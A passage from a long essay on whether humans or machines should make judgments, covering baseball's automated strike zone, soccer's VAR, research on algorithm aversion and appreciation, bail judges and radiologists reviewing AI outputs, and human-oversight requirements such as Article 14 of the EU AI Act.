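The philosopher Emily Ryall has considered whether sport would become less entertaining if technology removed controversial mistakes. Baseball has lost some of its old entertainment. Hinch says the benches are "a lot quieter" because players complain less to the umpires. But challenges are dramatic too. TSN describes a small surge of energy in the ballpark whenever a player taps his cap to challenge a call, and a Defector article is titled *For Now, ABS Makes Good Theater* (2026). The "for now" may matter,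 since CBS Sports thought the novelty was already wearing off after three weeks. It also noted that every challenge is in effect an advertisement for the sponsor, T-Mobile, which gives the league another reason to like challenges.

Sports leagues sell entertainment, so they can legitimately consider it when deciding how to officiate games. It may well favor a challenge system over both full automation and umpires alone, but it's a poor reason to let a known mistake stand. In the 1985 World Series, the St. Louis Cardinals were three outs from the championship when an umpire wrongly called a Kansas City runner safe at first base. Kansas City won that game and then the series. Fans have argued about the call for 40 years because they think the players should have decided the result.

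Tradition is an even weaker reason to keep human umpires, because camera-based grading had already changed their work by 2025. League figures in The Republic show that missed calls fell from 16.58 a game in 2016 to 10.88 in 2025. Umpires can now also get help during a game. The ESPN reporter Jeff Passan, quoted by Fox News (2026), says an umpire can talk to the machine's operator and learn that he has been calling strikes on pitches too far off the plate.

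Tradition may still be a reason to change slowly. Players built their careers on the old zone, and early in 2026 walks rose by about one percentage point, to 9.4% of plate appearances. This would justify a few years of adjustment, but not accepting wrong calls permanently.

The philosophers Johnson and Taylor made the argument from bad luck in a 2016 defense of fallible officials. According to Bordner, they think officials' mistakes teach people to accept their own vulnerability, and that luck humbles people by showing how arbitrary life can be. Bordner replies that a machine could do this too. If errors are good for players, the league could program the cameras to get 6.5% of calls wrong at random.

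That seems right about luck, but it may overlook vulnerability. In June 2010 the Detroit pitcher Armando Galarraga was one out from a perfect game, in which no batter reaches base. The umpire Jim Joyce then wrongly called a runner safe at first base. After seeing the replay, Joyce apologized in tears, and Galarraga forgave him. Nobody can forgive a random error generator like that. But that doesn't mean the league should keep mistakes so that people can forgive them. Players can already learn humility from bad bounces and injuries, and Galarraga never got his perfect game. In 2014 the league expanded its video reviews to cover calls like Joyce's.

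The remaining reason is that people simply prefer a human official. Bordner thinks this preference can't be argued for and doesn't need to be. Nobody has to justify wanting hurdles in a race, and people may want human officials in the same way. But this preference alone doesn't require wrong calls, since under full automation a person still stands behind the plate and announces each pitch. Someone who finds that unsatisfying must want the umpire to exercise judgment, and then has to say whether that is worth about eight wrong calls a game.

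### Soccer's objection to video review

In soccer, a human reviewer has drawn many of the same complaints. The video assistant referee (VAR) watches replays and advises the referee on goals, penalties and red cards. Sweden dropped its plans for VAR in 2024, after 18 of the 32 clubs in its top two divisions opposed it. Norway had introduced it in 2023, and some supporters protested by throwing fishcakes and tennis balls onto the field. In January 2025, 19 of the 32 clubs in Norway's top two divisions recommended abolishing it, but that March the national association's general meeting, where smaller clubs also vote, decided to keep it.

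Opponents of VAR object mostly to the delay and its effect on goals, so bias against machines can't be the main explanation for their opposition. Goals are rare, and for many people in the stadium, celebrating one is the best moment of the match. VAR cancels only a few goals, but the crowd can't be sure that any goal counts until somebody has checked it.

This is a better reason to accept wrong decisions than most of those offered in baseball, because it values the uninterrupted game rather than the errors themselves. Stopping play for a review also improves accuracy less in soccer. Cameras can show whether a player was offside, but there is often no agreed answer to whether a tackle deserved a red card, so the review may only replace one official's opinion with another's.

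The objection to delays depends on how long the check takes. Goal-line technology, which detects whether the whole ball has crossed the line, signals the referee's watch within about a second, so the objection to VAR's delays does not apply to it. Baseball already pauses after every pitch, so a 15-second challenge interrupts very little.

Swedish and Norwegian clubs are mostly controlled by their members, many of whom go to the matches. Television viewers see the replay at once and may care more about getting the decision right. The two groups could reasonably disagree about whether to use VAR even if they agreed on how much it improves accuracy and how long it takes.

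### Does anything outweigh a correct call?

Bordner argues that the values other philosophers defend don't outweigh accuracy, whether separately or together. These include the entertainment that Ryall considers, the humility that Johnson and Taylor want to teach, and the umpire's authority, which Collins, Evans and Higgins defend in *Bad Call*. The rules of a sport, he says, decide which facts matter. A home run, for example, depends on where the ball lands, not on how fast it left the bat. Once the rules make a fact matter, he thinks it is a bad choice to track it with an unreliable method when a better one is available.

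But he also thinks sports can have both accuracy and human officials if they change what the officials have to judge. Umpires do badly at balls and strikes because the zone is invisible and a fraction of an inch can decide the call. In American football, officials have to place the ball at the exact spot where a tackle stopped the runner, though the field has lines only at every yard. Bordner suggests placing it at the last yard line the runner touched, since an official can easily be wrong by an inch but hardly ever by a yard. Tennis could put its lines out of bounds and shape them so that a ball hitting one would bounce oddly. Baseball could borrow from backyard wiffle ball, where players often put a board behind the plate and count any pitch that hits it as a strike.

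Bordner rather likes the football proposal but thinks the tennis one would be ridiculous, and he expects many readers to find both repugnant. He takes that reaction as evidence against human officials. In his view, if people want both accurate calls and human officials but won't accept the changes to the game that would allow both, they should give up the human officials.

The last step doesn't follow, because they could give up some accuracy instead. A fan may like baseball as it is, with an invisible strike zone and catchers who frame pitches, and accept eight wrong calls a game to keep it that way. Bordner's rule against unreliable methods doesn't apply to this fan, because it holds only when other things are equal.

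Fairness is a stronger reason for accuracy. A batter who correctly lets a bad pitch go has a legitimate complaint if the umpire calls him out. The umpire's mistakes against the other team don't make up for it, especially if that team has the better catcher. But the complaint is weaker if he and the other players knowingly chose a system that allows such mistakes. The Triple-A poll suggests that most players and staff would accept them, and players lose more from a wrong call than anyone else in the game. Defendants at a bail hearing lose far more from a judge's mistakes, and they don't get to choose who decides.

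## Bias against machines and professional self-interest

Even if the reasons people give for keeping human judges are all sound, the judges may stay because of bias against machines or professional self-interest. A fan who praises the human element may just dislike machines, while a catcher who praises it may mainly want to protect pitch framing, a skill that helps him keep his job. Experiments have revealed much more about bias than about self-interest.

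### After seeing a machine make mistakes

The best-known evidence of bias is in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. In their first experiment, 361 people in a university laboratory played business school admissions officers. They used facts such as test scores and interview quality to forecast how real students had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts.

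One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how they turned out. Another saw 15 of the model's forecasts and the true results, a third did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on their own forecasts or the model's for the next ten students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. People who had seen the model's forecasts were much less likely to choose the model.

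The researchers got the same result from 1,036 people online, who had to guess how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. The model was off by about four places on average and people by about eight. *Reproducing the original findings*, a reanalysis of the data, gives the choices:

| What people saw before choosing | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Their own forecasts | 157 of 261 (60%) |
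| The model's forecasts | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 106 of 255 (42%) |

Most people who hadn't seen the model's forecasts bet on it, so they weren't against machines as such. The model's mistakes put people off, even though most of those who saw both its forecasts and their own saw it do better. Doubts about accuracy don't fully explain this. People who had seen both expected the model to get about 16 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves about 9, yet 58% of them bet on themselves. The average bonus would have been 49 cents for betting on the model and 30 cents for betting on themselves.

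People who had seen the model err were also less likely to choose it over a stranger's forecasts, so pride in their own forecasts can't be the whole explanation. But they were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people may be more averse to an algorithm that threatens to replace them, a threat many professionals face. The French Open's complaint that electronic line-calling isn't "100% reliable" also fits the general pattern, since nobody holds line judges to that standard.

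People are much more willing to use a flawed model if they can change its forecasts a little. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), the same researchers asked 288 people to forecast high school students' math scores and told them that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose to use the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, but 76% did when they could move each one by up to 10 percentiles. In a second experiment, the share was 47% with no changes allowed, 71% with changes of up to 10 percentiles, and 68% with changes of up to 2. People who could adjust the forecasts were also more accurate, because more of them used the model. Some of the demand for a human in charge may therefore be a wish for control that even slight adjustments can satisfy, much as a token reviewer closed the fairness gap in the hybrid experiments.

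Part of the effect may not be specific to machines. Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, in *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, report four experiments, one with a large language model. Mistakes that even a layperson could recognize put people off more than equally large mistakes that were harder to spot. People avoided another person who made a blatant mistake much as they avoided an algorithm that did.

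### When people prefer the machine

People often prefer a machine's advice if they haven't seen it fail. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, had 202 people guess someone's weight from a photograph. They then gave everyone the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off, and let them revise their guesses. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from earlier participants. The researchers measured how far each person moved toward the advice:

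weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess).

Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and then changed the guess to 153 would score 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. The average score was 0.45 for advice from the algorithm and 0.30 for advice from people. The researchers described one of their experiments to other researchers, most of whom predicted the opposite result.

The preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who made forecasts regularly also relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Both findings matter for institutions, because a doctor or judge deciding whether to adopt a machine is an expert comparing its judgment with her own.

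### Patients who think their case is different

*Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) found that people were less willing to use medical AI than an equally good human provider, and would pay more to switch from the AI to the human than the other way around. The paper attributes this to "uniqueness neglect," the worry that a machine will overlook what is unusual about one's own case.

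Resistance to medical AI was stronger in people who thought of themselves as more unusual. It disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalized, when a human provider kept the final decision, or when the patient was somebody else. The last result suggests that the worry about machines overlooking unusual facts is partly a bias, since such a machine would be just as bad for other patients.

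*Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020) drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same data. In three of the experiments, participants rated their preference from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning no preference and higher numbers favoring the AI. When they learned that the AI performed better than the human, their average rating was between 4.6 and 6.0. Longoni and colleagues replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* (2020) that they had never claimed patients always reject AI. They wrote that resistance is one consideration among several, and that better performance or a lower price can outweigh it. The two sides mostly agree that patients in the experiments preferred the better machine, but less strongly than they preferred an equally superior human.

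### Whether aversion has faded

General aversion to AI seems to have faded. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 results from two decades of experiments with 76,142 people. On average, people responded slightly worse to AI than to humans, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The difference was smaller in more realistic studies and close to zero in the most recent years. Growing familiarity with AI is a plausible cause of the decline, but AI also improved over the same period, and people may have been responding to that improvement.

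People's preference for a human is more persistent in personal matters. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes another pooled analysis, of 163 studies, which found that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. They tend to favor it for detecting fraud and resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnoses. The two analyses disagree about robots, which people liked less than other forms of AI in the first but more than algorithms in the second.

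*Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 3,000 American adults conducted in the winter of 2024–25. Respondents imagined having a rash that an AI would diagnose from a photograph, and chose between paired visits that differed in six ways, including the AI's performance. They were 18.4 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if a clinician was present.

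People may judge AI differently when they don't know they are dealing with it. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 300 participants couldn't reliably tell a language model's medical answers from doctors' answers, and they rated the accurate AI answers as more trustworthy than the doctors'. They rated low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers, so patients can also trust a machine too much.

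### How self-interest keeps a human in place

When the law reserves work for a profession's members, the profession doesn't have to persuade anyone that machines judge badly. Licensing laws generally forbid practicing medicine or law without a license, and the boards that enforce these laws consist largely of practitioners. Payment rules can have a similar effect. Medicare, for example, generally pays a professional fee for reading a scan only if a physician interprets it.

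Unions can slow automation through bargaining. Savard, in *The MLB’s Automated Ball-Strike System*, expects the umpires' union to oppose full automation and thinks labor law could make this opposition a significant hurdle for the league. That prediction seems at odds with reports that umpires prefer full automation to a challenge system.

Public bias against machines can give professionals a selfish reason to avoid them, even when their jobs are safe. Dietvorst and colleagues think people would forgive an admissions committee for an error more readily than an algorithm, even if the algorithm made fewer errors. An admissions director who fears blame therefore has a reason to keep the committee, even if he has no bias himself. TechTarget's *Physician AI use damages patient trust, perceived competence* describes a similar problem for doctors. In a study of 1,276 American adults, participants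 saw doctors who use AI as less competent and less trustworthy.

A Chicago company called Opternative let people test their vision at home with a computer and a phone. Software worked out the lens strength, and an ophthalmologist reviewed the result and wrote the prescription. South Carolina's optometrists, who earn money from eye exams and selling glasses, lobbied for a bill banning prescriptions based only on such a test. Governor Nikki Haley vetoed the bill in 2016 because she thought it protected one industry from competition, but the legislature overrode her veto.

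The optometrists also had a serious argument, because an in-person exam can reveal glaucoma and people who can renew their glasses prescriptions from home may skip it. The American Optometric Association also complained to the FDA about the test, and in 2017 the agency warned the company that it was selling the test without the required authorization. The company claimed only that its test matched an in-person exam, so the law did not clearly protect a less accurate human from a better machine.

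Radiologists in Sweden favored a machine that took over some of their work. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. In a trial led by Kristina Lång, a radiologist at Lund University, an AI rated each mammogram's risk, and only one radiologist read those it rated lower. The first results, published in 2023, covered about 80,000 women. The number of readings fell by 44%, and radiologists working with the AI found 244 cancers, compared with 203 under the usual method. But Sweden is short of breast radiologists, so the machine relieved them of extra work without threatening their jobs. This fits the finding in the analysis MIT describes that people like AI more in countries with lower unemployment.

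### Four tests for a stated reason

Motives are hard to observe, but four questions help to show whether a stated reason is the real one:

1. *Does the preference survive the error rates?* Someone who is worried only about accuracy should switch sides on learning that the machine makes fewer errors. Someone with another reason, such as legitimacy, need not, but should be able to say roughly how many extra errors it is worth.
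2. *Do the people who bear the errors share it?* Patients and defendants have no jobs to protect, so their agreement is evidence that the reason isn't just professional self-interest. They can still be biased.
3. *Would anyone replace a working machine with a less accurate human?* If not, people may be defending human judges only because they are used to them.
4. *Does the reason predict which decisions get automated?* If human judges stay because serious decisions need them, machines should take over the minor decisions first. If machines take over only where the profession is weak or short of staff, self-interest is a better explanation.

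The question about replacing a machine adapts the *reversal test*, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed in 2006 to detect bias toward the status quo in debates about enhancing human intelligence. They ask anyone who thinks raising intelligence would be bad whether lowering it would be good. Anyone who rejects both changes should explain why the present level is best. Bostrom and Ord accept some explanations, such as the burden of making the change.

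People sometimes have a good reason to go back from machines to humans. About two million Germans used voting machines in the 2005 federal election. In 2009 Germany's constitutional court ruled that this was unconstitutional because ordinary citizens couldn't check the count without technical knowledge. The court had no evidence that the machines had miscounted. Germany returned to paper ballots, which people count by hand, probably with a few more errors. The wish for a count that anyone can check therefore passes the reversal test.

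### The radiologist's signature

Suppose an AI tool reads a hospital's chest X-rays more accurately than its radiologists do, but a radiologist must still sign every report. The usual defense of such a rule is safety. In 2020 the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America told the FDA that the agency was unlikely to be able to ensure the safety of autonomous AI in radiology without more rigorous testing.

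Patients' wish for a clinician seems to survive information about performance. In the survey by Bracic and colleagues, people were 32.5 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if the AI was better than a specialist than if it was worse than a general practitioner. An AI that equaled a general practitioner gained 19.1 points. If the effects simply add up, the weaker AI is more attractive when a clinician is present:

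- AI equal to a general practitioner, with a clinician: 19.1 + 18.4 = 37.5
- AI better than a specialist, without one: 32.5

This calculation is rough, because the survey measured the average effect of each feature, not the effect of particular combinations. The survey was also about a rash, not an X-ray. And respondents may have expected the clinician to catch the AI's mistakes, in which case they were still choosing the option they thought was more accurate.

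FDA approval and certification by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known hospital system, each added 11.1 points, which together is more than a clinician added. Many patients may therefore want assurance that the machine is safe, and a clinician's signature is only one way to provide it. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* similarly found that regulatory approval increased people's intention to use an AI device about as much as clinician oversight did.

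The relevant comparison for the radiologists is between the tool's error rate alone and its error rate when a radiologist checks it. If they want to keep the signature for safety, they should be willing to give it up for any type of scan where a good trial shows that checking doesn't reduce harmful errors. A radiologist who would refuse whatever the trial found must have a reason other than safety.

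Patients, who are harmed by the errors, also seem to prefer a human. But every visit in the survey cost the same, and none involved a longer wait for a clinician. A patient who has to wait three weeks for a clinician to sign off on an X-ray might well choose differently, especially if he has a growing tumor.

The reversal test gives different results for different scans. Since 2022 ChestLink, a system from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, has had European certification to report on chest X-rays that it finds normal, with no radiologist involved. If a hospital had used such a system safely for ten years, it would be strange to hire radiologists to check those X-rays and make the reports less accurate. The hospital might well hire them for X-rays that show something abnormal, because a radiologist can compare the image with the patient's history and discuss it with the surgeon. It might also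 want to keep some people in practice in case the system failed, but none of these reasons requires a radiologist to sign off on every scan.

The pattern of automation is harder to interpret because both self-interest and concern for safety can explain it. The FDA's authorization of the autonomous eye exam shows that not every serious diagnosis needs a doctor's signature. Self-interest easily explains this exception, since the exam takes few patients from doctors and sends new ones to specialists. But concern for safety explains it too, because many of those patients would otherwise have had no exam. The Swedish trial is just as ambiguous because of the staff shortage. Better evidence would come from a country with plenty of radiologists. If they also gave up reading routine scans once a machine was shown to be reliable, self-interest would be an unlikely reason for the earlier signature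 requirement.

The tests are therefore evidence against requiring a radiologist's signature on every scan, but not against radiologists' concern for safety. Even a failed test would show at most that people aren't motivated by the reason they give. A radiologist who fears for her income may also be the first to notice that a tool misses tumors behind the collarbone, because few other people look at so many X-rays. The tool's maker has a financial stake too, so the hospital should check both sides' claims against its own scans.

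## When humans and machines check each other

Many institutions use both a human and a machine. For example, a radiologist signs the AI's report, or a judge sees a risk score before she sets bail. Institutions hope the machine will get most cases right and the person will catch its mistakes. But the person can also overrule the machine when it is right, so adding human review can make the results worse.

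### How selective a reviewer has to be

Suppose a machine makes yes-or-no decisions and a person reviews all of them. Let *m* be the share of cases the machine gets right, *d* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *h* the share of its correct decisions that she wrongly reverses. (This *h* is different from the one in Grove and Meehl's arithmetic.) She corrects *d*(1 − *m*) of all cases and spoils *hm* of them, so

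accuracy after review = *m* + *d*(1 − *m*) − *hm*.

Review therefore improves accuracy only if

*h* < *d*(1 − *m*)/*m*.

The table applies this to a reviewer who catches 40% of the machine's errors.

| Machine's accuracy | Errors in 1,000 decisions | Errors she catches | Wrong reversals that would cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 40 | 40 of 900 (4.4%) |
| 95% | 50 | 20 | 20 of 950 (2.1%) |
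| 99% | 10 | 4 | 4 of 990 (0.4%) |

If she wrongly reverses 1% of correct decisions, she adds about 10 errors with either machine, but she removes 20 with the 95% machine and only 4 with the 99% machine. A hospital that upgrades its AI and keeps the same reviewer could therefore turn a useful check into a harmful one, even though she works as well as before. The better machine's remaining errors may also be harder to spot, which would lower *d* and make the limit stricter.

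The formula counts all errors equally. If the errors she catches would have killed patients, and the ones she adds only lead to extra scans, review can be worth having above the limit.

### Bail judges who overrule a risk score

In one large mid-Atlantic city, bail judges receive a report with a defendant's risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. They can overrule the recommendation for any reason. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided there between 2016 and 2020. The judges overruled 18% of the algorithm's recommendations overall, including about 12% of those to release and more than half of those to detain.

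The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, so that a judge who wanted to release more people wouldn't look like a bad forecaster. Like the New York researchers, they used differences between lenient and strict judges to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct (missed hearings and new arrests) by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. When they overruled the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it and 10% did better. Nearly 70% would have done better by flipping a coin.

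These figures depend on the estimates for jailed defendants. If we assume the best or the worst about all of them, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. But the figures were similar under several methods that were more reasonable.

The successful judges had about as much experience as the others and overruled the algorithm about as often, for defendants with similar recorded facts. They seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also jailed more low-risk people after a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. They were much more likely to have worked in law enforcement.

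All these judges generally made up their minds from the written report before a hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes. The study therefore can't show how well a judge would do if she questioned the defendant before deciding.

In the Wisconsin trial of the Public Safety Assessment, by contrast, the judge did better than the score. The judge's decisions differed from the score's recommendations in 30% of cases when the judge couldn't see them and in 24% when the judge could. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that this small shift toward the score left the judge's error rate unchanged. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the same trial, also found little overall effect, but some signs that the score made the judge more lenient toward women and stricter toward men it rated as risky.

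Yet the judge with the score did better than the score alone, so the overrides in Wisconsin helped on balance. This fits the formula, since a weak machine leaves more errors to correct, and a reviewer can make more wrong reversals and still improve the results.

A recommendation can also influence a judge without telling her anything new about the defendant. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. This is likely because judges expect less blame if a defendant they released on an algorithm's advice commits a crime.

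### Radiologists with an AI's opinion

Radiologists are trained to weigh evidence from several tests, so they might use a machine's advice better than bail judges do. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* with 227 professional radiologists reading chest X-rays. Each radiologist read X-rays with no other information, with an AI's estimate of the chance of disease, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The ground truth was the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because most of the diseases have no definitive test.

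The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its estimates, they moved their own about 18% closer to the AI's, but they were no more accurate on average and were slightly slower. Having the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve their accuracy.

The average effect is small because gains in some cases roughly cancel out losses in others. The radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that a disease was absent, and worse when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own. They also treated it as an independent second opinion, although both opinions came largely from the same X-ray. For example, a radiologist might suspect disease because of a faint shadow, and the AI might then give disease a 40% chance because of the same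 shadow. If she treats the AI's estimate as a new reason for suspicion, she counts the shadow twice.

The radiologists did know things that the AI didn't. A statistical formula that combined each radiologist's unaided estimate with the AI's was more accurate than 86% of the radiologists and more accurate than the AI alone. As Meehl's work would suggest, the radiologists' information was useful, but a formula combined it with the AI's better than they did.

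Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital should usually give a case either to the AI or to an unaided radiologist, and rarely to a radiologist with AI. The AI they tested dates from 2019, and with a newer one, hospitals might need a radiologist less often. But a better AI wouldn't by itself stop people from counting the same evidence twice.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

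Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without adequate checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes the resulting errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A radiologist makes the first kind of error if she diagnoses a tumor that isn't there because the AI marked one, and the second if she misses a tumor because she stopped looking when the AI marked nothing.

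Experience reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of which came with a deliberately wrong suggestion from an AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A real tool would be wrong less often, but radiologists would then have even less reason to be on guard.

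The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if the correction took extra effort or if they had a favorable attitude toward AI.

People who distrust a machine make the opposite mistake and reverse its correct decisions. In the formula, automation bias lowers *d* and distrust raises *h*. One reviewer can show both, as the radiologists did when they generally gave an AI too little weight but let its uncertain estimates mislead them.

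A British study of breast screening shows why wrong reversals are hard to avoid. Two people normally read each mammogram in Britain, and a panel settles the cases that need a further decision. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) describes a test in which Google's AI replaced the second reader for about 45,600 past cases. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, acted as the panel. They filtered out many of the AI's false alarms but also overruled it in 93 cases where it had correctly flagged a cancer.

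Doctors had found most of those 93 cancers only later, between screenings or at the next one. These were the cancers that people find hardest to see, so the panels weren't necessarily careless. When a machine flags something a person can't see, the person has no easy way to tell whether it is a real finding or a false alarm. The arrangement performed about as well as two human readers and needed an estimated 46% fewer readings, but it missed some of the cancers the AI had found.

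### What the experiments show together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that tested humans alone, AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, used AI agents to collect and analyze newer experiments, all involving generative AI. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations, where 0.5 is usually considered medium-sized.

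| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Effects pooled | 370 | 1,955 |
| Combination compared with humans alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People usually do better with AI's help, but the pair usually does worse than whichever of them is better alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no such loss when it was limited to experiments from 2022 and 2023. That might have meant people were learning to work with AI, but the update found a loss again.

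The "better of the two" is a demanding standard, because researchers learn which one did better only after the experiment, while an institution has to choose in advance. Luck can also make the winner look better than it is. The update's estimate of the loss uses only 171 of its 1,955 effects, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. The researchers also checked only 30 papers at each stage of the AI agents' work.

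The 2024 analysis also found that combining humans and AI tended to beat either alone when the humans were better at the task, but that adding a human tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. Institutions that keep a human because the machine is new and unreliable may therefore be right for now, but human review becomes harder to justify on accuracy as the machine improves.

### When the machine has the last word

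Letting the machine make the final decision avoids some of these problems, since a machine doesn't get bored or defer to an umpire. But people may decide differently when they know a machine can overrule them. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) studied how tennis umpires reacted after players were first allowed to appeal to the Hawk-Eye cameras in 2006. Hawk-Eye had already recorded where balls landed at some earlier tournaments, so the researchers could check umpires' calls in 698 men's matches, some played with the threat of an appeal and some without.

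For balls within 10 centimeters of the line, the umpires' own error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower once players could appeal, though this could be due to chance. Knowing that the cameras would correct them didn't make the umpires careless. But on serves within 2 centimeters of the line, their error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points, a relative increase of about 23%.

The umpires had started calling more of the closest balls "in." The rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points on balls that landed just out, and the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points on balls that landed just in. Umpires have a reason to prefer "in" calls under the rules. If Hawk-Eye overturns an "in" call during a rally, the point ends because the ball was out. An "out" call stops play, so if Hawk-Eye overturns it, the umpire has to decide whether to replay the point or award it, in front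 of a crowd and annoyed players.

The comparison isn't a randomized trial, and the tournaments without appeals mostly took place earlier. When Almog and colleagues compared only events they had observed under both systems, the shift was smaller and less certain. But within single matches, umpires tended to avoid repeating the kind of mistake Hawk-Eye had just exposed.

The final decisions still improved. Out of every 100 close calls, about 13.9 were wrong before players could appeal. Once they could, umpires got about 12.5 wrong, and appeals corrected 3.4 of those, leaving about 9. In the formula's terms, Hawk-Eye is a good reviewer because it reverses very few correct calls, but its *d* is low because it corrects only the errors that players challenge, which are about 34% of mistaken "in" calls and 22% of mistaken "out" calls.

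A change like the umpires' would matter more in a court of law. In Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?* (2024), Almog imagines a bail judge whose release decisions an algorithm can overturn. She might start jailing more people to avoid being overruled.

### Laws that require a human overseer

Lawmakers have mostly chosen to have a human oversee the machine, rather than the reverse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls human oversight "the safeguard every regime relies on." Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 laws, bills and official guidelines. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, some stress that officials may depart from its advice, and the strictest require "meaningful" human involvement.

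Green objects that these policies assume people can check algorithms, although most research suggests they can't do it reliably. He thinks the policies therefore create a false sense of security. A government can adopt a faulty algorithm on the grounds that an official will check it, and when the official misses an error, the agency and the vendor can blame the official, as in Elish's "moral crumple zone".

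He doesn't want governments to let algorithms decide alone. Under his proposal, before using an algorithm for a serious decision, an agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable and give evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the explanation, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without approval.

The evidence since 2022 supports Green's demand for proof more than his general pessimism. The Wisconsin judge improved on the score, and so did a tenth of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city. But nobody could have known this without measuring it, and a law that only requires a human's involvement does not require that measurement.

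Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes further than most of the policies Green examined. It applies to high-risk AI systems, including many used in courts, credit decisions and medical devices. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the people who do this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
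- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

If a system identifies people remotely, for example by matching faces on a camera with a watchlist, two qualified people must generally confirm each match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires organizations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

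This covers much of what a person needs in order to answer for a decision. But Article 14 sets no standard for how many errors an overseer must catch or how many correct decisions she may reverse. An overseer who knows about automation bias may still be unable to resist it.

The Act as passed in 2024 set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most high-risk uses and August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028.

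### How to make review work

Defenders of human review can fairly reply that most of these studies tested ordinary people in badly designed jobs. An institution could choose better reviewers, train them, or divide the work differently.

Choosing better reviewers could help a great deal, judging by the 10% of bail judges who beat the algorithm. They are hard to find because they were no more experienced than their colleagues. Angelova and colleagues had about 600 cases per judge and the outcomes for everyone released. A court with such records could let only its best judges overrule the score, though the others would probably object. A hospital could identify its best reviewers faster by mixing old scans with known diagnoses into each radiologist's work and counting the AI errors she catches and the correct results she reverses.

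The evidence for training is weaker. Although the radiologists in the American experiment had read about the AI's accuracy and seen 50 examples of its output before they started, they still combined its estimates badly with their own. Having people decide before they see the machine's answer is more promising. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the techniques that reduce over-reliance. It also reports that explanations can make over-reliance worse, but help when checking the machine's answer is much easier than working it out alone. Deciding first should help a reviewer catch more errors, but there is no obvious reason it would stop her from reversing correct decisions.

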